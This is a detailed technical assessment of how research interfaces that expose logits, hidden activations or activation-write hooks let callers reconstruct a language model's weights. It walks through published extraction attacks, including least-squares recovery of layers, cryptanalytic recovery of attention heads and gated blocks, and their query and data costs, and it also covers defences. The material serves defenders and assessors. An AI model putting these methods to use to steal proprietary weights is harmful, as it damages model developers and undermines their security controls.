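Suppose a model has three tokens and a width of two, its hidden vector (a, b) satisfies a² + b² = 1, and its logits are (2a, b, 0). A caller can tell from the rank that every logit vector lies in a plane. The vectors also satisfy (z₁/2)² + z₂² = 1, so they lie on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. A caller who works out the ellipse's shape knows how much W stretches each direction, which narrows the unknown matrix G to an unknown rotation or reflection. No further query could remove this remaining ambiguity, because of the symmetry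 in the residual stream.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, recovered the ellipse of a model with one million weights and a width of 64, with only slight errors. Wider models require many more answers and much more computing time. An ellipse in h dimensions has about h²/2 unknown coefficients, so a model as wide as the reference model needs about 33.6 million answers. The researchers estimated that these would cost $16.5 million at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, through an interface that returns only a few log-probabilities at a time. Fitting the ellipse takes time proportional to h⁶. They extrapolated from runs at widths of up to 256 on 64 processors that the fit would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-weight model, but they offer this figure only as a rough guide.

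Neither number makes a research interface secure. Full logits remove the need for repeated queries, and a very large cluster could in principle perform the 8,192⁶, or about 3 × 10²³, operations in days. Memory is a harder problem, because the best method needs to store about 8,192⁴, or 4.5 × 10¹⁵, numbers. The better reason not to worry is that the caller gains little. Even taking just 8,192 logits from each answer, the caller must collect 550 GB of data, almost four times the size of the whole model, to determine only about 34 million more numbers.

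The same difficulty makes the ellipse useful as a signature. Anyone who has extracted a model's image can make up logits that lie in it, but Finlayson and colleagues know of no way to make up logits on the ellipse without first fitting it. They projected outputs from several open models into each other's images and found that the outputs were still closer to the true source's ellipse by several orders of magnitude. The distance also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it. They suggest that a developer could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could then settle a dispute over whether the model produced a harmful output. This protection is weaker than a cryptographic signature, since forging the ellipse is difficult but not known to be impossible. Altering the logits also removes the signature.

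### Log-probability access in late 2026

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns. This blocks the methods that need both, but not those that use the bias alone. The researchers proposed adding noise to the logits, or adding random extra dimensions that make the model look wider than it is.

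Access has since narrowed further. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its main interfaces, still lists up to 20 log-probabilities per position and a logit bias from −100 to 100, but warns that support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, so under this rule they could still return log-probabilities, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer it. OpenAI scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 to shut down on 28 September 2026 and the main gpt-3.5-turbo model on 23 October.

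The slower attacks need only a logit bias, but the official pages don't make clear which newer models still accept one. An unofficial reference by mixaill76 lists logit bias among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject. A caller who couldn't set the temperature would also get randomly sampled tokens instead of the most likely one, and would have to repeat queries to average out the randomness.

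In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced official support for log-probabilities in the Gemini interface on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The interface returned them for the chosen token and its top alternatives, up to a maximum of 20 according to the reference for LangChain, a third-party software library. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum whether the lack of support in newer models was a fault (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), and was told that it was intended and that Gemini 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities. The same user reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. That exchange doesn't cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October 2026.

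Two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, also ignore the caller's temperature, top-p and top-k settings, according to Schmalbach's blog post on Google's migration guide. Carlini and colleagues had identified unrestricted temperature and top-k, which limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, as other ways to infer logits. Defence against weight theft is probably not the only reason for these changes. OpenAI's rule depends on whether the model reasons before it answers, which suggests that the design of reasoning models explains at least part of the change.

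The output-matrix attack fails if the interface returns only 20 log-probabilities per prompt and the caller can't influence them, however many prompts the caller sends. Each prompt produces a new hidden vector, which has 8,192 unknowns in the reference model, but the response supplies at most 20 equations, so more prompts widen the gap. The attack needs at least h logits for the same hidden vector. A caller can get them only if the interface returns that many or accepts a bias that brings other tokens into the returned set. Developers of a research interface that does either should assume that callers can obtain the output matrix.

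## Assessing permission to read hidden activations

Most of a transformer's weights sit in matrices that turn one activation into another. A caller who can read the activations on both sides of such a matrix can compute the matrix directly. Put the inputs for several tokens in the rows of X and the corresponding outputs in the rows of Y. Then

Y = XW,

and only W is unknown. The logit attack left an unknown matrix G because the caller saw outputs without inputs. Seeing both removes it. The equation has exactly one solution once X contains as many independent rows as W has inputs, where independent means that no row is a weighted sum of the others.

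Suppose the rows of W are (2, 1) and (−1, 3). A token with input (1, 1) produces (1, 4), and a token with input (1, 2) produces (0, 7). The inputs differ by (0, 1) and the outputs by (−1, 3), so the second row of W must be (−1, 3). Subtracting that from the first output leaves (2, 1), the first row. A token with input (2, 2) would not have helped, because its output is twice the first. With extra tokens and slightly inaccurate readings, the caller uses least squares, which finds the W whose predictions have the smallest total squared error.

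### One layer, matrix by matrix

The reference model's feed-forward block has three matrices. The gate matrix's output goes into the nonlinear function, and the other two are the up and down matrices from the earlier discussion of symmetries.

| Matrix | What the caller must read | Independent tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query, key and value | Normalised stream; queries, keys and values | 8,192 |
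| Attention output | Each head's averaged values; what attention adds to the stream | 8,192 |
| Gate and up | Normalised stream; both 28,672-number results | 8,192 |
| Down | Neuron activations; what the block adds to the stream | 28,672 |
| Output matrix | Final normalised vector; logits | 8,192 |

The caller can compute some items in the middle column from others, so the interface doesn't have to return them all. The caller can normalise the stream without knowing the learned gains, which then become part of the next matrix. They can also compute the averaged values from the queries, keys and values, since comparing and averaging use no learned weights. Llama models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, but the rotation is part of the public architecture, so the caller can undo it. Recovering the embedding matrix takes no algebra, since a caller who reads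 the stream before the first layer for all 128,256 tokens has the whole matrix.

With all these readings, none of the symmetries described earlier protects anything, because they change numbers that the caller can see.

The down matrix requires the most tokens, 28,672. The caller can use the same tokens for all 80 layers and solve the layers in parallel, because each layer's true input is visible and errors in one layer don't carry over to the next. A single prompt of the maximum length contains more than four times the required number of tokens. The calculation takes fewer than 10^16 operations, which a single data-centre graphics processor can do in minutes.

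The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. Reading the stream around each block, the queries, keys and values, and both expanded vectors takes 13.4 MB per token, or 385 GB for 28,672 tokens. The caller can reduce this by reading everything for only 8,192 tokens, which is enough to solve every matrix except the down matrices. The caller can then calculate the neuron activations, so the other 20,480 tokens needed for the down matrices require only stream readings. This lowers the total to 164 GB, not much more than the 141 GB that the weights occupy. An interface with all these hook points therefore effectively gives read access to the weights, unless a cap on output or poor data prevents this recovery.

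Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove a version of this result for fully connected networks. Their algorithm takes each layer's activations, reverses the nonlinear function, and solves for the weights and biases by least squares. It works for almost every choice of inputs and weights, and needs one input for each neuron in the widest layer, plus one for the biases. They also show that this number cannot be lowered in general, because with one fewer input, almost every network in their example has close neighbours that compute different functions but give identical readings.

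The proof requires a nonlinear function that never gives the same output for two inputs, such as tanh. Llama's function, SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e^(−a)), fails this condition because it dips to about −0.28 and climbs back towards zero as a becomes more negative. If the interface returns the gate's values only after this function, each negative value could come from two different inputs. The caller can get around this by discarding the negative values for each neuron, since a positive value has only one possible input. For a neuron whose gate is positive on 1% of tokens, this raises the number of tokens needed from 8,192 to about 819,000.

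### Removing hook points

Hiding the gate and up results gives much less protection than it might appear to if the developer still returns neuron activations, which interpretability researchers often want. A caller can still use least squares to solve for the down matrix, which holds 27% of the layer's weights. For the gate and up matrices, the caller can work on each of the 28,672 neurons separately. Each neuron gives a nonlinear but small problem with 16,384 unknown weights.

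If the developer also hides the neuron activations, the caller sees only the feed-forward block's inputs and outputs. The block has 704.6 million unknown weights and each token supplies 8,192 equations, so the caller needs at least 86,016 tokens to have as many equations as unknowns. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered blocks of this type from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. Each block had 1,024 inputs and 3,072 neurons, and they solved for 128 of its outputs. Three of the six layers took about 28.5 million queries each, more than 500 times the number needed for the equations to match the unknowns.

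Even that result came under favourable conditions. The target used 64-bit arithmetic, and Shi and Fu chose every input, including pairs of opposite vectors and tiny steps in chosen directions. A caller who can only read activations has no such control. In four lower-precision tests on several models, the typical output error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and no copy matched every stored weight.

If the interface returns only the residual stream between layers, the caller sees attention and the feed-forward block as one nonlinear function per layer. Dividing the layer's 855,654,400 weights by the 8,192 values returned per token gives a floor of 104,450 tokens. The earlier floor of 108,000 also included the embedding and output matrices. Symmetries inside the layer again hide some details from the caller, for example the order of the neurons and how each head's values divide between the value matrix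 and the attention output matrix. Accounting for these symmetries would lower the floor by only about 20 tokens.

When a prompt has one token, that token can attend only to itself, so its attention proportion is always 1 and the attention output is a linear function of the input. Sarangi and colleagues use such prompts to solve for the product of the value and output matrices. They then find the attention proportions in a longer prompt and use their logarithms to solve for the product of the query and key matrices. For one head of width d, this takes d + 1 prompts. For several layers with up to h heads each, their guarantee requires d(2h + 1) + 1 prompts, or about 1.06 million at the reference model's width and 64 heads. The proof does not cover normalisation or feed-forward blocks.

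A more general theorem in the same paper covers any sequence of smooth layers, but for the reference model's layers it requires about 69 billion input sequences. The lower bound from counting is 104,450 tokens. These figures are so far apart that neither can be used to predict how much data a working attack would need.

Sarangi and colleagues tested reconstruction on very small networks, including a tanh network with 33 weights and biases and a two-layer attention stack with 128 weights. They trained one copy on the final outputs alone and another layer by layer on the hidden activations. For the attention stack, the layer-by-layer copy became essentially exact with nine inputs, while the output-only copy needed about 31. For the tanh network, the output-only copy's error stayed much larger than the layer-by-layer copy's as inputs were added. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of four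 neurons couldn't be rebuilt from outputs alone, although hidden activations gave an almost exact copy. However, the researchers had picked an unusually jagged function for that test. The failure also reflects the difficulty of training from a random start, so it doesn't prove that the outputs contained too little information.

The experiments suggest that a caller who can read the stream after every layer could train 80 replacement layers separately, each on the original layer's inputs and outputs, instead of looking for the original weights. Each token would provide 8,192 target values per layer, far more guidance than a distiller gets from text. The experiments used networks with about a hundred weights, which are too small to show whether this would take fewer resources than distilling a model with 70 billion. Until someone tests it at a realistic scale, an assessor should treat the full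 set of stream readings as possible read access.

Access to a single hook point is much safer. If the interface returns only the stream after layer 40, the caller sees the combined result of 40 layers. Those layers contain 34.2 billion weights, plus the embedding matrix, so the floor rises to about 4.3 million tokens. More importantly, the caller can no longer solve for each layer separately. Sarangi and colleagues prove that the outputs on 2q + 1 inputs determine the function of a smooth network with q weights, which is 141 billion inputs for the reference model. But the theorem gives no practical way to find the weights.

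The two ends of the model are exceptions. A hook before the first layer exposes embedding rows. If the caller also gets logits, a hook after the final normalisation exposes the output matrix without the unknown G.

### Why the simple count can be too low

The count assumes exact readings and inputs that spread evenly in every direction. Let X̂ be the inputs the caller records, with error F, and let E be the error in the recorded outputs. If X̂ has enough independent rows, the least-squares estimate Ŵ satisfies

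‖Ŵ − W‖ ≤ (‖E‖ + ‖F‖·‖W‖) / σ_min,

where the bars measure the size of a matrix and σ_min is the smallest singular value of X̂. It measures how strongly the inputs vary along their weakest direction. If that direction is very weak, a small rounding error becomes a large error in the weights. F is zero when the interface returns the exact 16-bit inputs that the model used, but the outputs still contain rounding. Any noise the developer adds to the outputs also goes into E.

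If the inputs to the earlier 2 by 2 matrix are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the true outputs are (1, 4) and (0.99, 4.03). An interface that rounds to one decimal place returns (1.0, 4.0) for both. The caller then calculates the matrix's rows as (1, 4) and (0, 0) instead of (2, 1) and (−1, 3). This wrong matrix gives the right output for any multiple of (1, 1), and nearly the right output for inputs close to one. For (1, −1), however, it gives (1, 4) when the correct output is (3, −2).

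Even with ideal data, recovering the weights from the minimum number of tokens is sensitive to small errors. If the entries of X were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, σ_min would typically be about 0.006 with 28,672 tokens and about 70 with twice as many. A sensible caller would therefore collect at least 57,000 tokens.

Ordinary text is not ideal data because the tokens in a passage share a language and a subject, and their activations tend to crowd into a limited set of directions. GPT-2 Small, which left a few directions unused in Carlini and colleagues' tests, is a mild example. If a direction varies a thousandth as much as the strongest one, it makes up about 0.1% of a typical output, while rounding to the usual 16-bit format can change a number by up to 0.4%. The caller can average out the rounding errors, but cutting them tenfold takes about a hundred times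 as many tokens, or 5.7 million instead of 57,000. Varied text in many languages, with code and random strings, would help. So would permission to overwrite activations, which lets the caller set well-spread inputs directly.

Rarely active neurons cause a similar problem in the down matrix. A neuron that fires on one token in 100,000 has about a three in four chance of never firing in a sample of 28,672 tokens, in which case the caller can't determine its row of the matrix. Biswas and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this in three ReLU networks with 32, 56 and 256 hidden neurons. On more than 200,000 inputs, the third hidden layer had zero, one and two neurons, respectively, that never switched on. In the fourth layer, the attack recovered the weight directions of 5 of 8, 0 of 8 and 0 of 64 neurons. Networks whose inactive neurons let 1% of the signal through did better, at 6 of 8,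 2 of 8 and 54 of 64. But the researchers had relaxed the acceptance test for those networks and used the true weights to check candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inactive neurons.

None of this is dependable protection. The errors are largest in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so a copy with many wrong weights may still work well on such text. The developer can measure the conditioning for an assessor by computing the singular values of each layer's activations on realistic text. It can also solve for the matrices as an attacker would and test the result.

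### What a held-out test can miss

A proper test of a recovered copy needs text unlike the text used to recover it. Biswas and colleagues rebuilt a network with 256 hidden neurons after recovering only 139 weight directions. The copy agreed with the original on all the evaluation inputs, but these resembled the training data, and the researchers had used them to help decide when to stop training. Agreement was 43% on inputs drawn from two broader distributions. They also recovered 807 directions from an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons, but the finished copy agreed with the original on only 58% of images.

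These results come from an assisted attack, so they don't measure how much hidden activations leak by themselves. The researchers studied an attacker who sees only predicted labels, but their software also read hidden activations to group measurements by neuron. It read the true weights of earlier layers too, so that errors in recovering those layers wouldn't carry forward. A caller with full read access to activations wouldn't need those weights, because the interface returns each layer's actual input.

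Mistakes still build up when the copy runs by itself. Leaving out biases, Biswas and colleagues bound the error after layer i by

Uᵢ = ‖Ŵᵢ‖·Uᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ·Bᵢ₋₁,

where eᵢ is the error in that layer's weights and Bᵢ₋₁ limits the size of its input. Each layer enlarges or shrinks the error it receives and adds its own. The formula applies to their networks, which have no residual stream, but the same thing happens in a transformer. An assessor should therefore test each recovered layer on true inputs and then test the assembled model, since 80 layers that each look accurate may not make an accurate model together.

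### When the caller can compute the activations

Sometimes a caller doesn't need permission to read activations, because most of the model is public. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) studied classifiers made from a public language encoder and one private final layer. The encoders were BERT-base (12 layers, width 768, about 110 million weights) and BERT-small (four layers, width 512, about 29 million weights). The private layer had only 1,026 to 2,307 weights and biases.

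The caller runs each sentence through the public encoder to get X and asks the private service for log-probabilities. The differences between the classes' log-probabilities then give linear equations for the private layer's weights. Solving them recovers the weights exactly, except for a vector that could be added to every class's weights without changing any probability. When the developer had left the encoder unchanged, the copies gave the same label as the original on every test input. A sentiment task with two classes took one more query than the encoder's width, and a task with three classes took twice as many queries as the width. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues warn that solving with the minimum number of queries can be numerically unstable, and recommend collecting extra queries.

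The attack became much less accurate when the developer had fine-tuned the encoder too. The public encoder then gave only approximate inputs, and F in the formula above is their error. At the highest fine-tuning rate tested, agreement fell to 83% for BERT-base and 79% for BERT-small on the sentiment task. On the other task, it was 44% for both models, compared with about 33% for guessing. Fine-tuning the encoder also made the classifiers far more accurate, so a developer would usually do it anyway. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues got somewhat better copies by first training an imitation of the whole model and then solving for the final layer using the imitation's activations. With more queries, these copies were up to three percentage points more accurate than imitation alone.

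The choice of text also mattered. With BERT-small on the three-class task, a copy solved from nonsense strings agreed with the fine-tuned original on 88% of new nonsense strings but only 33% of real examples. Copies solved from real task text did better on real examples. A developer monitoring for strange inputs would therefore miss the most useful queries, because they look like legitimate use.

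*Gecko* (2026) describes a more recent system that also puts a private one-layer head on a public encoder. The paper tests security by training imitation models on the class probabilities the system returns. Reusing the public encoder gave the attacker no consistent advantage in this test. The least-squares attack solves for the head without training anything, so a developer using this design should also run it before concluding that the head is safe.

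## Assessing permission to write activations

Interpretability researchers overwrite activations to learn what causes a model's behaviour. Reading a neuron shows only that it was active when the model gave an answer. To test whether the answer depended on that neuron, researchers change its value and run the rest of the model, as in the NNsight experiment that overwrote three neurons.

Permission to write activations matters for leakage because it lets the caller send vectors instead of tokens. A caller who can overwrite the residual stream before layer 40 can give that layer any input, such as all zeros, a single nonzero entry, or two vectors that are exact opposites. Attacks that recover weights exactly assume the caller can choose inputs this freely, which isn't possible with tokens alone.

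### What writing adds to reading

If a caller can overwrite the neurons in a feed-forward block and read the block's output, setting one neuron to 1 and the rest to 0 makes the output equal to that neuron's row of the down matrix. In the reference model, 28,672 such writes give the whole matrix with no equations to solve. Repetitive text and rarely active neurons, which are a concern for a caller with only read access, don't matter here because the caller chooses which neurons are active.

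If the interface also returns neuron activations, two writes per input give the gate and up matrices. The caller sets one entry of the block's normalised input to a chosen value and the others to 0. For a given neuron, let a be the gate matrix's result and b the up matrix's result, so the activation is p = SiLU(a)·b. Let q be the activation for the opposite input. Shi and Fu use the identity SiLU(a) = a/2 + (a/2)·tanh(a/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Here it gives

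p + q = ab, and p − q = ab·tanh(a/2).

Suppose the two activations are 1.762 and 0.238. Their sum is 2 and their difference is 1.524, so tanh(a/2) = 1.524/2 = 0.762, which gives a = 2 and b = 1. Dividing a and b by the value the caller wrote gives the two weights.

Together, these steps return one number for each of the layer's 704.6 million feed-forward weights, or 113 GB for all 80 layers at 16 bits per number. Rounding would leave small errors, which the caller could reduce by repeating the writes with different values. An assessor should treat this combination of hook points as read access to about 80% of the model's weights, unless an output cap prevents the extraction.

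Published attacks tackle a harder case, in which the caller sees nothing inside the block.

### Finding where a neuron switches on

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered ReLU networks of the size used to classify handwritten digits from chosen inputs and the resulting outputs. A ReLU network's slope is constant between the points where neurons switch on or off. As in Jagielski and colleagues' attack, the attacker searches along a line for a point where the slope changes, then measures the slope on each side.

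Suppose one neuron contributes 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) to the output. At the boundary where the neuron switches on, the output's slope changes by 8 in the x₁ direction and by −12 in the x₂ direction, so the neuron's incoming weights are in the ratio 2 to −3. The boundary passes through (1, 1), which fixes the bias at 1 on the same scale. The attacker can't separate the factor of 4 from the incoming weights, but this is the harmless rescaling symmetry described earlier.

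The slope change doesn't show which side of the boundary the neuron is active on, because 4·ReLU(−2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1) is active on the other side and produces exactly the same change. The 2020 attack resolved this sign ambiguity with a search whose running time grew exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search with polynomial-time methods and extracted a network with 1.2 million parameters. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) extended end-to-end extraction to deeper networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) examines the case where the network returns only a label.

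Current language models mostly lack these sharp bends because they use smooth functions such as SiLU. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to smooth functions, including SiLU, that become nearly linear outside a narrow region. But the networks they studied apply the function to each value separately. A Llama feed-forward block multiplies two learned values together, and attention mixes information between tokens, so both needed new methods.

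### Attention heads

Attention is easy to attack when there is only one head. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a head that returns one number for the last token. The query and key matrices combine into a single matrix W, and the value matrix and output weights combine into a vector v. The outputs can reveal only these products.

Suppose tokens are single numbers, v = 3 and W = 1.10. A prompt containing only the token 1 returns 3, which is v, because the head has nothing else to attend to. The caller then sends the tokens 2 and 1. Their attention scores are 2.20 and 1.10, and the difference of 1.10 gives the first token 75% of the attention. The head returns 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 3 = 5.25. The caller works out the 75% from where 5.25 falls between 3 and 6, then calculates log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, which is W.

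With tokens of width d, each two-token prompt gives one linear equation for one column of W, so d² + d prompts recover everything. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove this for any width. Heads usually work with far fewer dimensions than the stream, 128 instead of 8,192 in the reference model. For a head that works with r dimensions, a randomised version of the method needs a number of prompts proportional to rd. Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that the method tolerates small errors in the answers, under conditions that keep the attention proportions away from 0 and 1.

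With several heads, the caller sees only the sum of their outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that different sets of heads can produce the same sum. For example, two heads with the same W always attend to the same tokens, so only the sum of their v vectors affects the output. Two later papers therefore recover a simplified version in which such heads are merged. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, tested their attack on six heads with tokens of width 8 and recovered the parameters to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹.

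Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, separate the heads by repeating a token. The caller sends one altered token followed by m copies of the original. As m grows, each head gives the altered token less attention, at a rate that depends on how strongly the head prefers it. After the caller subtracts the answer for the original token alone, the response is

R(m) = Σ cᵣ·r / (m + r),

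with one term per head, where r measures the preference and cᵣ is the change in the head's value. If two heads have preferences of 1 and 3 and both changes are 1, the responses for one to four copies are 1.25, 0.93, 0.75 and 0.63. Those four numbers determine both preferences and both changes. Further prompts, which add the chosen alterations together, show which result belongs to which head.

For H heads, the method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries and recovers the merged heads in an unknown order. At the reference model's width and 64 heads, that is about 17 billion queries per layer, each returning one number. Precision is a more serious limit, because two heads that attend similarly produce almost the same curve. Kim and Kim, who did their own calculations with 180 digits, construct a pair for which a small error in the answers becomes an arbitrarily large error in the parameters.

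Both teams also attacked small one-layer transformers with ReLU feed-forward blocks, but these had no normalisation or residual stream.

### Gated feed-forward blocks

Shi and Fu's attack on isolated Llama-style feed-forward blocks uses curvature instead of bends. The caller takes tiny steps around a chosen input and measures how the slope of each output changes. Each neuron adds to this curvature in a pattern set by its gate and up weights. A search through the combined patterns finds the direction of each neuron's gate weights, but not their size or sign.

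The caller recovers the rest from pairs of opposite inputs. Half the difference between the two outputs doesn't depend on the gates' signs, so the caller uses it to fit the size of each neuron's gate weights and the product of its up and down weights. In half the sum, a neuron's contribution changes sign when its gate does, so the caller can use it to solve for the signs. The caller still can't determine the order of the neurons or how scale is split between each neuron's up and down weights.

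These tests used trained weights, so they are more relevant to real models than most work in this area. On six Qwen layers with high-precision arithmetic, the median error on new inputs was between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's size. In a Llama block, the attack found all 8,192 gate directions in a reduced problem with 256 input coordinates. It also recovered a Gemma block using all 1,152 of its inputs and outputs.

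Shi and Fu stress that they queried the block directly, and that nobody has worked out how to obtain its inputs and outputs from a model's final answers. A research interface with a write hook before the block and a read hook after it would give an attacker those inputs and outputs directly.

### A whole transformer block

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) studies the closest published match to a research interface. The target is a complete layer with attention, a feed-forward block, two normalisations and two additions to the residual stream. The caller chooses the vector for every token and sees only the last token's stream after the layer. An interface would provide this access if it let callers overwrite the stream before a layer and read it afterwards, but hid everything in between.

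The attack has to separate the effects of the attention weights from those of the feed-forward block, because the block receives a vector that already depends on the attention weights and the layer then adds the block's output to that same vector. Zheng and colleagues do this in four stages.

First, they find the aggregate value map M, the sum over all heads of each head's value matrix multiplied by its output matrix. Like Sarangi and colleagues, they use one-token prompts, so for a token x, attention adds N(x)M to the stream. The caller sends x and −x and halves the difference between the outputs. In a Llama-style block without biases, this cancels the even part of the feed-forward output. The remaining feed-forward part is cubic for small inputs, so making x ten times smaller reduces the attention term tenfold and the feed-forward term a thousandfold. This works because the small constant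 in the normalisation formula dominates for very small vectors, so normalisation no longer stretches them to a fixed length.

Blocks with ReLU and biases need different prompts, which contain several copies of one token followed by zeros. A zero in the last position makes every head attend equally to all tokens, and the caller varies the number of copies to isolate M. The attack also switches to zero-padded prompts for FP16, because this 16-bit format can't represent the smallest inputs.

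The second stage recovers the feed-forward block. A caller who knows M can calculate exactly what the block receives for any one-token prompt, then subtract the known part of the stream from the answer to get the block's output. Zheng and colleagues fit a network to these inputs and outputs, because tiny steps like those Shi and Fu used would disappear in 16-bit rounding. They use more neurons than the target has, since a network of the right size tends to get stuck on a poor fit. For ReLU blocks, they merge duplicate neurons and discard the surplus. For Llama-style blocks, they calculate the fitted network's curvature and search it for gate directions.

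The third stage separates the heads. Reversing the sign of every token changes the sign of the attention output but leaves the attention proportions unchanged, because each score multiplies two tokens and both signs flip. The answers to a prompt and its opposite therefore give two sets of equations for one unknown vector, the stream between attention and the feed-forward block. By solving them, the caller gets the attention output for any prompt. The caller then separates the heads using prompts with pairs of tokens placed symmetrically around the last one, and recovers each head's matrices from two-token prompts with a calculation much like the 75% example above.

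Finally, the caller adjusts all the recovered parameters together until the copy's outputs match the answers already collected as closely as possible. This gives two matrices per head, one for the attention scores and one for the values, plus the feed-forward weights. The caller still doesn't know the separate query, key, value and output matrices or the normalisation gains, but a copy can compute the same function without them.

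Zheng and colleagues ran the attack 72 times on layers with random weights, and every run succeeded. The largest Llama-style layer had a width of 256, eight heads, 1,024 neurons and 1,049,088 weights. The table gives its results in 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic and in two 16-bit formats, including BF16, the usual one for language models. The error is the difference between the copy's output and the original's on new random prompts of five tokens, as a share of the output's size.

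| Arithmetic | Queries | Queries per weight | Returned numbers per weight | Output error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP64 | 268,088 | 0.26 | 65 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 268,088 | 0.26 | 65 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 333,624 | 0.32 | 81 | 0.11% |
| BF16 | 268,088 | 0.26 | 65 | 0.82% |

The largest ReLU layer had 788,224 weights and took 368,432 queries, or 0.47 per weight.

The caller makes fewer than one query per weight, but each answer contains 256 numbers, so the caller collects 65 to 120 numbers for every weight, far above the minimum of about one. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that queries per weight fall as layers get wider, but the count of returned numbers per weight does not fall. For Llama-style layers in BF16, it rises from 54 at width 64 to 57 at width 128 and 65 at width 256. An assessor who sets a budget should count returned numbers, since a cap on queries alone would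 become looser as the model got wider.

The 16-bit copies don't contain the exact stored weights. In BF16, the worst-recovered head in the largest Llama-style layer was off by 1.2% and the worst neuron by 0.8%. Part of the output error probably comes from the original's rounding, because Zheng and colleagues ran the copy in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Several layers at once

Zheng and colleagues also describe a concurrent attack from November 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers* by Lin and colleagues. It recovers an equivalent model with several Llama-style layers, including the rotation of queries and keys by position. The caller must know this rotation. The attack separates the effects of different layers by changing the scale of the inputs, so the caller needs only permission to write vectors at the start and read the stream at the end, with no hook points between layers.

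Its other assumptions are much less realistic. The model must return the final stream for every token, and the experiments ran small synthetic models in 128-bit arithmetic. That format stores 112 fraction bits per number, while BF16 stores seven. The attack relies on small differences between outputs, so its success at 128 bits is weak evidence that it would work at 16 bits.

### How far the attacks are from a production model

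Each layer of the reference model has about 816 times as many weights as the largest layer Zheng and colleagues attacked. Their formulas for the number of queries in each stage give 31.2 million queries per layer at the reference model's dimensions. Each answer contains 8,192 numbers of 16 bits, so the answers total 512 GB per layer and 41 TB for all 80 layers, about 290 times the size of the weights. Collecting them under RAND's sample limit of 400 KB an hour would take almost 12,000 years.

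This extrapolation assumes that the same number of samples per neuron is enough at that width, which nobody has tested. The value matrices account for 60% of the queries, so a better method for that stage could reduce the total considerably. The query count also excludes the computation and memory required. Storing the curvature patterns for the gate search takes about 67 million numbers in the largest tested layer and 1.9 trillion in a reference-model layer. Shi and Fu have a variant that avoids storing full curvature matrices, so memory may not remain an obstacle.

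The attack also doesn't handle two features of the reference model, position-dependent attention and heads that share keys and values, which Zheng and colleagues leave to future work. However, neither feature interferes with the first two stages in BF16, which use only one-token prompts. A lone token gets all the attention whatever its position, and shared values don't prevent the caller from finding the sum M. By the same arithmetic, those two stages would take 34 GB per layer, or 2.7 TB in total, and would target the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights.

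Random weights may be easier to recover than trained ones. The proofs assume that neurons and heads are distinct and that the caller can reach the inputs where each neuron changes state, but training can produce near-duplicate neurons and heads, and neurons that barely affect the output. Shi and Fu's results suggest that trained feed-forward blocks are still vulnerable, at least in high precision. Li and Wang (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, recovered approximate weights of two small trained models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, for about $1 in queries. But their attacker saw the models' activations in shuffled order, which is more than Zheng and colleagues' attacker sees.

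Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the architecture, and an assessor should too. A model's depth protects it only if the interface has few hook points. If callers can write activations before any layer and read them after it, they can attack an 80-layer model one layer at a time, and each attack is as hard as if the model had only that layer. Errors could still build up when the caller joins the copied layers, but Zheng and colleagues' single-layer tests don't measure this.

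Many large models also use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace one feed-forward block with many, called experts. A small router sends each token to only a few of them. None of the attacks that Zheng and colleagues compare covers these layers. The caller would have to work out which experts produced each answer, and each expert adds more weights to recover. But a caller who can write vectors could stay close to one input, where the router's choice is unlikely to change, and study those experts separately. Until someone tests this, an assessor shouldn't count the router as a defence.

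The gap is also closing quickly. The two multi-head attacks and Shi and Fu's paper date from August 2026, and Zheng and colleagues' paper from 3 December. They disclose that language models helped them check proofs and write the numerical software, and an attacker could use language models in the same way.

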